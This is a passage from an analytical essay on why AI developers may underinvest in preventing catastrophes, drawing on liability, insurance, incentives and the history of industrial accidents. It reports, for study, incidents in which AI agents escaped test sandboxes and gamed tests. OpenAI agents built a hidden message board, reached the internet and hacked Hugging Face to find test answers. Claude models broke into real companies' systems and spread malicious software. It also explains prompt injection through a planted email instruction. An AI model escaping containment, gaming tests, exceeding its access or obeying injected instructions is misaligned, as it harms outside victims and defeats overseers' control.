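Suppose a runaway AI would do $10 trillion of harm, and a system that could shut it down quickly would limit the harm to $2 trillion. If $2 trillion would already bankrupt the developer, its owners would gain nothing from the system, like the owners of the $1 billion plant. Limited liability is therefore a strong explanation for neglecting accidents much bigger than Deepwater Horizon, but a weak one for neglecting accidents of that size, at least at the largest developers.

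### Who would be liable?

A court might not make the developer pay, although we have assumed so far that it would. A model's behaviour depends on both the company that trained it and the customer who gives it instructions. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents for dividing the blame between them or deciding how careful a developer has to be. Legal experts told Eastland that existing product-liability and cybersecurity law may not be strong enough to deal with AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own.

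Sometimes an AI developer has no customer to share the blame with. In 2026, OpenAI agents trying to pass a test broke out of it and hacked into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible. A court might agree, but it would not have to follow Bessent's opinion.

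The Trump administration has nevertheless made liability central to its approach. Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But if a developer expects to escape liability half the time, the threat of having to pay gives it only half as much incentive to prevent an accident.

The administration has also relaxed one kind of liability. In November 2026, a White House task force advised federal agencies to limit enforcement for at least twelve months against AI companies that voluntarily report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The advice applied to regulators, so victims could presumably still sue.

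Some members of Congress want clearer rules. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards settling who pays, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of three serious bills before Congress in early December, but says most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

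The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have set common rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement.

Clearer liability would give developers more reason to prevent accidents they could pay for, but even the strongest liability bill can't make a company pay more than it has.

### What insurers cover

Insurance could supply some of the missing money. Trout reports that brokers expect ordinary business policies to cover most AI accidents seen so far, such as false answers from chatbots. Few of those policies mention AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour.

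Existing insurance policies may not fully cover a catastrophe. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failure. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, one of these exclusions would probably apply. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. In Trout's example, a company with a $5 million limit suffers a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, and the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

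Insurers have become more cautious about smaller AI accidents too. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to build up the AI insurance market. Munich Re, Chubb and several startups, including Trout's employer, have begun to sell AI insurance, but when Trout wrote, it covered only small and medium-sized accidents.

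Insurers are cautious partly because they have no past AI catastrophes on which to base a price. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should make them price the most severe AI risks too. The prices would be rough, but they would at least give a developer's leaders an outside estimate to compare with their own.

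*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that the developers would own together. Each developer would lose money if any one of them had an accident, so they would have a reason to enforce standards and review each other's incidents.

Trout's model for this is the American nuclear industry. Operators that want cover from its mutual insurer must join an industry body that inspects their plants, and the insurer uses the inspections to set its prices. But the industry created both organisations only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when operators already had liability insurance from another insurer. That insurance did not prevent the accident, although it may have prevented others.

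A $20 billion policy would cover only 0.2 percent of a $10 trillion disaster. The payout would hardly matter, so compulsory insurance could make such a disaster less likely only through inspections and safety rules.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Weil argues that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts should add punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's own losses, for the much larger harm that the developer risked.

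Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion a year, and the same flaws in its systems cause a smaller accident about once a year that does $100 million of harm. If courts added $10 billion to the damages for each smaller accident, the developer would pay the full expected cost of the disaster while it still had the money. A safeguard that halved both risks would then save the developer about $5 billion a year, equal to the reduction in expected harm.

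The proposal could also help when leaders misjudge the danger. Ordinary liability has little effect on someone who thinks a disaster is impossible, but even that person would find it hard to ignore a $10 billion bill every year.

One problem with this approach is that courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The highest estimate of the chance of the Fukushima tsunami was about 200 times the lowest. With the same spread, punitive damages for one accident could be anywhere from $50 million to $10 billion.

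The proposal also relies on frequent smaller accidents with the same cause as the catastrophe. If such accidents happened only once a century, the bill for each would have to be $1 trillion, which few developers could pay. If the worst dangers caused no smaller accidents first, courts would have nothing to charge developers for. The Hugging Face hack looks like the kind of accident Weil has in mind, since agents that escape from a test may do more damage when they are more capable. A court could learn much less about the risk of catastrophe from a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy.

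American law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive damages in the example are a hundred times the compensation. Congress could change the first rule, but perhaps not the second, because the Court based it on the Constitution.

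Finally, a company that owed $10 billion for every accident it admitted would have a strong reason to hide accidents. Dattani complains that most cases already end in settlements written by lawyers, without an expert investigation. Weil's proposal would probably need strict reporting rules, with penalties large enough to deter companies from hiding accidents.

### Would the government rescue them?

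A developer might take more risks if it expected the government to rescue it. Trout thinks a rescue would require a disaster big enough to force the government to act and an industry too important to abandon. Such a disaster is possible, and American administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as vital to national security and the economy.

When AI companies asked for government involvement in September 2026, Bessent said the administration would not give them a "liability shield" and that they could slow down whenever they wanted. But a government can sincerely refuse to shield a developer before a disaster and change its mind afterwards, especially if the army and half the country's companies depend on that developer's models.

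The government could also help by paying for the emergency response, supporting the victims, or giving the developer favourable loans or contracts. According to Trout, such help was quite limited after Deepwater Horizon. Trout adds that a disaster might instead lead to harsh new regulation, which would make a rescue less likely. A government could also keep a developer's models running while its shareholders lost everything, much as a bankrupt airline can keep flying under new owners. So developers may reasonably expect some help, but shareholders who count on keeping their money seem too optimistic.

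### Leaders who expect to be there

Short tenures explain less about AI developers than about BP. The average plant manager at Texas City stayed nine months, but Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since founding it in 2004 and controls most of the votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost all matters, though a separate trust chooses most of the board. They keep this control until fewer than three of them remain in the holding company, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). Altman has less formal protection at OpenAI, but when the board tried to remove him in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit and he returned.

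These leaders also expect the most dangerous systems soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reportedly expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two or three years (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). Pringle reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at no more than 10 percent. Using that upper limit and spreading the risk evenly over the decade would give a chance of about 5 percent over the next five years, twice the accident risk that the refinery manager faced in the earlier example.

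A leader who believes such figures can't expect to leave the job before the danger arrives. But a leader who is still there when disaster strikes would suffer only part of the harm. Stockton Rush was aboard the Titan when it imploded, and the risk to his own life hadn't made him careful enough.

Self-interest can also favour taking a risk that could kill the person taking it. Suppose skipping a safeguard adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. At the $9 million per expected death that Viscusi and Zeckhauser use, the added risk to a leader's own life is equivalent to a $90,000 loss. Even for someone who valued their life a thousand times as highly, the loss would be $90 million, while a 1 percent stake in Anthropic was worth $17.5 billion at the end of its first day of trading. For everyone else, the added risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Few people weigh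 their lives against money at a fixed rate, and leaders may care a great deal about other people. But if leaders do take enough precautions, concern for others must be the main reason.

### Who can leave or cash out first?

The tenure explanation may still apply to people below the founders. Someone who runs tests for dangerous capabilities could cut them short to meet a release date, then join another company before anyone discovered what the tests would have found. OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman AI, which Trout cites as evidence of neglect. When a team like that breaks up, the people who take over its work may not know which questions it left open.

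Turnover could also change who makes the decisions. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, has accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", according to Pringle. If the most worried people are the most likely to leave, those who remain will be less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind. However, researchers who leave can warn the public more freely than those who stay.

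People can also sell their shares without leaving. An employee who plans to sell everything in six months has about the same financial horizon as a manager who plans to leave in six months. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Fortune reports that they can do so without losing their vote. They would then have the same power over safety decisions but a fifth of the money at stake. This might make them less careful, but they would also gain less from a gamble, and people who give away most of their wealth may not be thinking mainly about their own returns.

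Anthropic's listing exposes it to another short-term pressure, because it now has quarterly forecasts to meet. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts. Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no control over the company, so they can't easily force its leaders to cut safety spending. But Anthropic has $895 billion of spending commitments and may need to raise more money. A falling share price would make that more expensive, and would make it harder to keep employees who are partly paid in shares.

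So far investors don't seem to have penalized Anthropic for being cautious. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Four days later the shares were well above their first-day closing price. But six weeks is a short delay, and investors might react differently to one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

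## Do AI developers overlook the danger or grow used to it?

Leaders with a lot to lose can still neglect a danger they don't believe in, as Stockton Rush did. But several heads of the big AI companies often talk publicly about catastrophe.

### Leaders who say the danger is real

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 percent earlier that year. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). All three set conditions that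 depended on what their competitors would do.

Disaster myopia is the tendency to ignore a danger when its probability falls below some threshold or memories of the last disaster fade. It is a poor explanation for AI leaders who put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. That estimate is far above any such threshold, and these leaders are worried about a disaster that has never happened, so their concern doesn't depend on memory.

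Other leaders sound calmer. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that the industry didn't need a slowdown because market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe, according to Fortune. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the danger. These leaders may be short-sighted or they may be right, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their views against.

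The institute's grades are weak evidence that companies with worried leaders take more care. It asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while Mistral failed. Those grades fit the pattern, but xAI also failed, despite Musk's worries about AI. The grades also depend partly on what companies say, since one of the six categories covers what they tell the public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers have serious concerns about advanced AI themselves, so they may favour leaders who share them. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers adapt a model and add their own safety controls. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, meaning plans for keeping very powerful systems under control.

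### Why a stated belief may not change a budget

Suppose the leader of an AI company believes there is a 25 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe in the next ten years, and that the company accounts for a fifth of that chance. The company's share of the expected loss is $500 billion. A safeguard that cut that share by a tenth would be worth $50 billion to everyone affected. If the leader refused to spend $5 billion on it, disaster myopia could not be the reason, because by the leader's own estimate the benefit would be ten times the cost. The leader might be ignoring harm to other people, or might not expect the safeguard to work.

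The leader of an AI company might also think that most of the danger comes from others. If the heads of five companies each put the overall risk at 25 percent and their own company's contribution at 1 percentage point, together they have accounted for only about 5 of the 25 points. They could all be right if criminals or governments were the main danger, but more likely some of them are underestimating their own company's contribution.

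Trout expects this kind of overconfidence in a young industry with many startups, along with a "winner's curse". Suppose five founders estimate the chance that a new kind of system would cause a disaster. The true chance is 5 percent, and they guess 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percent, which is right on average. If each is willing to build the system only at a risk below 2 percent, only the founder who guessed 1 percent will build it. That founder thinks the system is a fifth as dangerous as it is, even though the founders as a group have no bias.

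This doesn't describe Amodei or Musk, who gave high estimates and went ahead anyway. It may better describe smaller decisions, such as whether a particular model is safe enough to test. A company can think that AI as a whole is very dangerous and that its current models are not. In August 2026, Anthropic's second risk report raised its rating for the risk that its models would act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, but only from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). That is compatible with Amodei's 25 percent estimate, which was about future AI in general. But a safety budget for this year's model probably depends more on the company's view of its current models than on its view of AI as a whole.

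### A record that goes out of date

No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far, but that is weaker evidence of future safety than a refinery's clean record. A refinery stays roughly the same from year to year, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

A developer that had released ten equally risky models without a catastrophe could be 95 percent confident only that the risk was below about 26 percent per model. If the risk was growing, the record would be even weaker evidence that the next model was safe. Suppose the first model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and each new model doubled it. There would be a 90 percent chance that the first ten models caused no catastrophe, even though the risk from the eleventh would be 10 percent.

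Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The same risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, a program that screens for dangerous uses of its models involving known chemical and biological weapons.

Developers had much more to learn from after the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other people's computer systems.

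### The message board at OpenAI

On 8 May 2026, during training, OpenAI gave an AI agent a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory, a service that supplied software to the isolated computers ("sandboxes") where agents worked. It failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that was also stuck used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file.

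Other agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May they had a working message board and a way onto the internet, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

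A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. Between 10 and 13 July they used login credentials that people had left exposed online to break into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

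The agents were looking for the answers to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed. They carried on because they had read online that the test also checked how they reached the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't. OpenAI also found that some earlier training had rewarded agents for similar cheating.

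OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever models as capable as the ones involved use tools in training or tests. If staff get a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of that used to run the models it covers.

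### Anthropic reads its old transcripts

Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days it found three incidents, all in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's model, Claude, was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

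In one incident, the test's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude broke into the company's systems and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs of that test, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another incident, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, a newer model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

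According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims the company had reached had not noticed anything. In August, the company found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

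Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later retracted this view. Researchers took the model that had uploaded the malicious software, reran it from various points in the record, and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model kept going until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

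Dillon and Tinsley's subjects faced the same choice with near misses. Someone who attributes the incident to a cable plugged in by mistake will fix the cable, while someone who thinks the model would have attacked anyway has to worry about everywhere else it runs. Anthropic took the first view for a few weeks and then moved to the second, which suggests that it was willing to accept an unwelcome conclusion. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated version of the software incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

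According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its hacking tests and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It also built a program that blocks attempts to escape from a test, and it asked outside testers to check that every task has a solution and to tell models what is off limits. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had previously argued there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

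### Are these good enough substitutes for an accident?

Companies can use the incidents for precursor analysis. Suppose agents escape from a test five times a year and 1 escape in 1,000 would end in catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe would then be about 1 in 200. Companies can now start counting escapes, but nobody has data on what share of them would end in catastrophe, and that share will probably rise as models become more capable. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

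AI companies can also produce evidence by experiment. Anthropic suspected that models which learn to cheat in training become more willing to do harm, so it trained one on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before that training and several of the company's public models misbehaved less. Refinery operators have no equivalent test, because they can't build a second refinery and neglect it on purpose. But the experiment can only show the kinds of misbehaviour that its designers thought to simulate.

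Feedback about AI exists, but it is harder to tell whether companies act on it before something goes badly wrong. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all supplied internal models and information for the report. The pauses came only after the Hugging Face attack in July.

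Anthropic took some precautions before July. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work. It says it did this because its models were becoming more capable and its exposure was growing faster than its defences. TEPCO, by comparison, took more than five years to order a calculation. But Anthropic admits that it overlooked its tests in this work, especially the ones that other companies ran.

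It is too early to say how long the lesson will last. After a nearby hurricane, the firms that Dessaint and Matray studied held extra cash for less than two years. Monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers is an obvious place to save money, and a developer that goes two years without an incident might decide it needs less. If developers cut monitoring in 2028 without better evidence that their models are safe, disaster myopia will seem a much better explanation than it does now.

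### "It worked last time"

In his Embrace The Red essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that the AI industry risks getting used to warning signs, as NASA did before the Challenger disaster.

Rehberger is concerned about companies that let AI systems act on their own output without checking it. Language models make mistakes and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. For example, an AI assistant that sorts a manager's email might receive a message containing an instruction to forward the company's contracts to a stranger. The assistant may obey because it cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from text it was only supposed to read.

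In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an AI assistant will read. Companies usually see no successful attack, so they give the assistant more freedom and stop having a person check what it does. Rehberger, quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, worries that nobody will take prompt injection seriously until it causes large and well-publicised losses.

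A record without accidents is especially misleading when the danger comes from attackers. Suppose an assistant reads 200 emails a day and would obey 1 in 100 malicious ones. If nobody sends any malicious emails for a year, it will have a perfect record after 73,000 emails. If 1 in 1,000 emails is malicious the next year, the assistant will read about 73 malicious ones, and a company with 1,000 such assistants can expect about 730 successful attacks. The assistants will be no more vulnerable than before, but attackers will have noticed that they are worth attacking, perhaps because companies have started trusting them with more.

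NASA's engineers could see that the O-ring erosion departed from the design. But a company using AI agents for the first time may have no rule about how far to trust them, so it can become careless without lowering any standard.

### Warnings that fell within experience

The events at OpenAI in June 2026 slightly resemble the O-ring case. Staff saw something odd, investigated, found an explanation and let the work continue. But this happened within two months, which is little time to grow used to warning signs, and the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The test may also have disguised the problem, because staff running a hacking test expect some hacking alerts.

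A closer parallel comes from Anthropic, which had already described milder versions of both faults, the biased reasoning and the recklessness, in the documents it publishes with its models. One model had reasoned its way to fixing prices in a simulated business, and another had searched for users' passwords and keys without permission. Anthropic released models with the same faults, and said the more serious incidents that followed were not a new kind of misbehaviour. NASA's engineers reasoned similarly when they accepted worse erosion because it was still "within experience".

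The parallel with NASA is limited. Anthropic called the new incidents serious, said they had changed its view of how much harm the known faults could do, and added tests for them, whereas NASA widened the range of damage it accepted. Also, every model has faults, so a developer that released only faultless ones would never release anything. But Anthropic does less well on Feynman's test of whether anyone understands the anomaly, since it looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one.

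### Promises that gave way

Most big AI developers publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each one triggers. Because the frameworks are written down, outsiders can see when a company departs from them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit, which the reviewers called moving the goalposts.

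The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has documented individual cases. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the group, describes four of them.

In August 2025 xAI set a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of dishonesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can write and run code. Whether or not the rule applied, a week is too short for xAI to have grown used to breaking it. Either xAI had not thought about which models the rule covered, or it was unwilling to hold back a product.

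In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. Its framework seemed to require that models with that rating have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. This was the first time the rule could have applied to hacking, so a run of earlier exceptions can't explain why OpenAI interpreted it narrowly when following it would have been inconvenient.

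The same month, Google released an update to the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new safety tests after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests covered it, and later said that Google had done additional tests that confirmed it was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the update had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

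Of the four cases, Google's most resembles normalization of deviance. If a company assumes that the previous model's tests cover each new model, a series of modest changes can produce a model very different from any it has tested. But Google's case involves only one update, and if Google did run the extra tests, its failure was in not publishing them.

In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its original policy's commitment to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said the commitment had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding one could have forced a ruinous delay. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also mentioned competitors who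 were not bound by any such promise.

Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight. If a refinery had to close whenever an inspector found a thin pipe, its managers would want inspectors to miss thin pipes. A softer rule may produce more honest measurements, but then nothing obliges the company to act on them. Anthropic did delay a training run in November 2026, as described earlier, but it could have decided not to.

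None of the four companies said that it could relax because nothing had gone wrong. They cited the wording of a rule, tests they had already done, or the disadvantage of keeping a promise that others had not made. The lack of a disaster may still have made these decisions easier. It is hard to imagine Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause in the month after an AI disaster, and all four cases came before the incidents of July 2026. However, commercial pressure is a simpler explanation for the timing of the xAI, OpenAI and Google cases, since each arose when the company had a product ready to release.

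### Staff who have not got used to it

Many of the people closest to AI models are worried about the models' misbehaviour. We would expect them to be relaxed about it if AI companies had come to see it as normal. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making models behave as intended, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several felt that executives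 did not understand how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic's first point is hard to dispute, since an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

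Two dozen anonymous sources are too few to show what most employees think, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the article is still some evidence against the idea that these companies have stopped noticing the danger. The situation at Anthropic and OpenAI is more like the night before the Challenger launch, when managers decided to go ahead despite engineers' objections.

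At NASA, managers gave the lowest estimates of the risk, but at AI companies some of the highest public estimates come from executives. Executives and staff at these companies may therefore disagree less about the danger than about what to do, so it matters who can stop a model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers, and they could not tell whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

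## Does competition push safety spending down, and does it do so in AI?

Several AI developers have made their safety promises depend on what their competitors do. Banks in the 1970s could have argued that their caution also had to depend on their competitors, and Guttentag and Herring saw some merit in that argument. They thought a bank that charges enough to build a reserve against a rare shock will probably lose business to banks that ignore the shock, and that competition may drive the prudent bank out of the market.

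Suppose a bank's foreign loans go bad about once in 50 years and wipe out all its capital. To cover that loss, the bank needs to earn an extra 2 percent of its capital every year, so it has to charge borrowers more. A rival that ignores the danger can lend more cheaply, and it has a 67 percent chance of going 20 years without the loss. The prudent bank may run out of customers long before the rival fails. If the loss came about once in 5 years, the rival would have only a 1 percent chance of lasting 20 years, and the prudent bank could wait for it to fail.

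From 1973 to 1980, an average of 66 institutions a year entered the market for international bank loans. In a survey, 70 percent of banks said that aggressive pricing by newcomers was a very important source of pressure on their margins.

Banks could protect their returns for a while by holding less capital. Suppose a bank lends $100, holds $10 of capital and makes $1 a year, a return of 10 percent. If new competitors push its profit down to 80 cents, it can get back to 10 percent by cutting its capital to $8. A $9 loss, which it could have barely survived with $10 of capital, would now bankrupt it.

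A bank with patient owners could avoid this pressure by lending at home until its rivals failed. But two-thirds of the banks in the same survey said that international lending was more profitable than domestic lending, so staying out would have been expensive. Large profits can also tempt a bank even without competition from newcomers. In the fifteenth century, the Medici bank forbade its subsidiaries to lend to kings and princes but then made exceptions, and defaults by two rulers contributed to its decline.

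### Drifting towards an accident

Guttentag and Herring's prudent bank knows what it is giving up. But competition can also gradually reduce safety without anyone deciding to, as the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997).

Rasmussen pictured a firm's way of working as a point inside three boundaries, which mark where the firm goes broke, where staff have more work than they can handle, and where accidents happen. Managers look for cheaper methods, which moves the firm away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ones, which moves it away from overwork. Both kinds of change tend to push it towards an accident. Managers can see from the accounts how close the firm is to bankruptcy, and tired staff complain, but often nobody can see how close it is to an accident.

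One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had designed the ship, planned the harbour, set the timetable and managed the loading. Each could make a sensible saving in their own area without seeing how it combined with the savings others made.

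Normalization of deviance explains how people come to accept departures from a standard. Rasmussen's model adds a reason why those departures keep going in the same direction. The model implies that stronger competition makes a firm drift faster. But it is hard to test, because an investigator can describe almost any accident afterwards as the result of drift.

### When running out of money is the bigger worry

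Evans and Gilpatric (2017), in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress*, modelled firms that could fail because of either an accident or bad business. As Trout describes the model, owners have a reason to keep their firm in business because they lose its future profits if it fails. Whether this makes them more careful depends on which kind of failure is more likely.

Suppose a start-up will be worth $10 billion to its owners if it survives the year. A safeguard costing $20 million would cut the chance of a ruinous accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which is worth $50 million to them. With secure funding, they would buy it. But if the cost and delay also raised the chance of investors giving up on the company from 20 percent to 21 percent, the owners would lose another $100 million on average, so they would not buy it.

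In the model, firms can also take too much care if their main worry is an accident. Trout points out that the model assumes safety only costs money, which is less true if a safer product also sells better.

### Do firms with less money have more accidents?

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher in one year had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents in the next. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so it doesn't seem to come from some airlines having managers who are better at both profits and safety.

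Rose found the effect mainly at smaller airlines and no clear effect at the largest. Regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or those airlines may have found it easier to borrow in a bad year. Accident risk also did not rise in the data after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. This is evidence against the simple view that competition makes flying dangerous, although federal safety rules stayed in force.

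Later results for airlines are more complicated. According to BYU, Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Airlines close to their targets may have had the most to gain from a small cut in safety spending, like the firms in Caskey and Ozel's study that just met analysts' forecasts.

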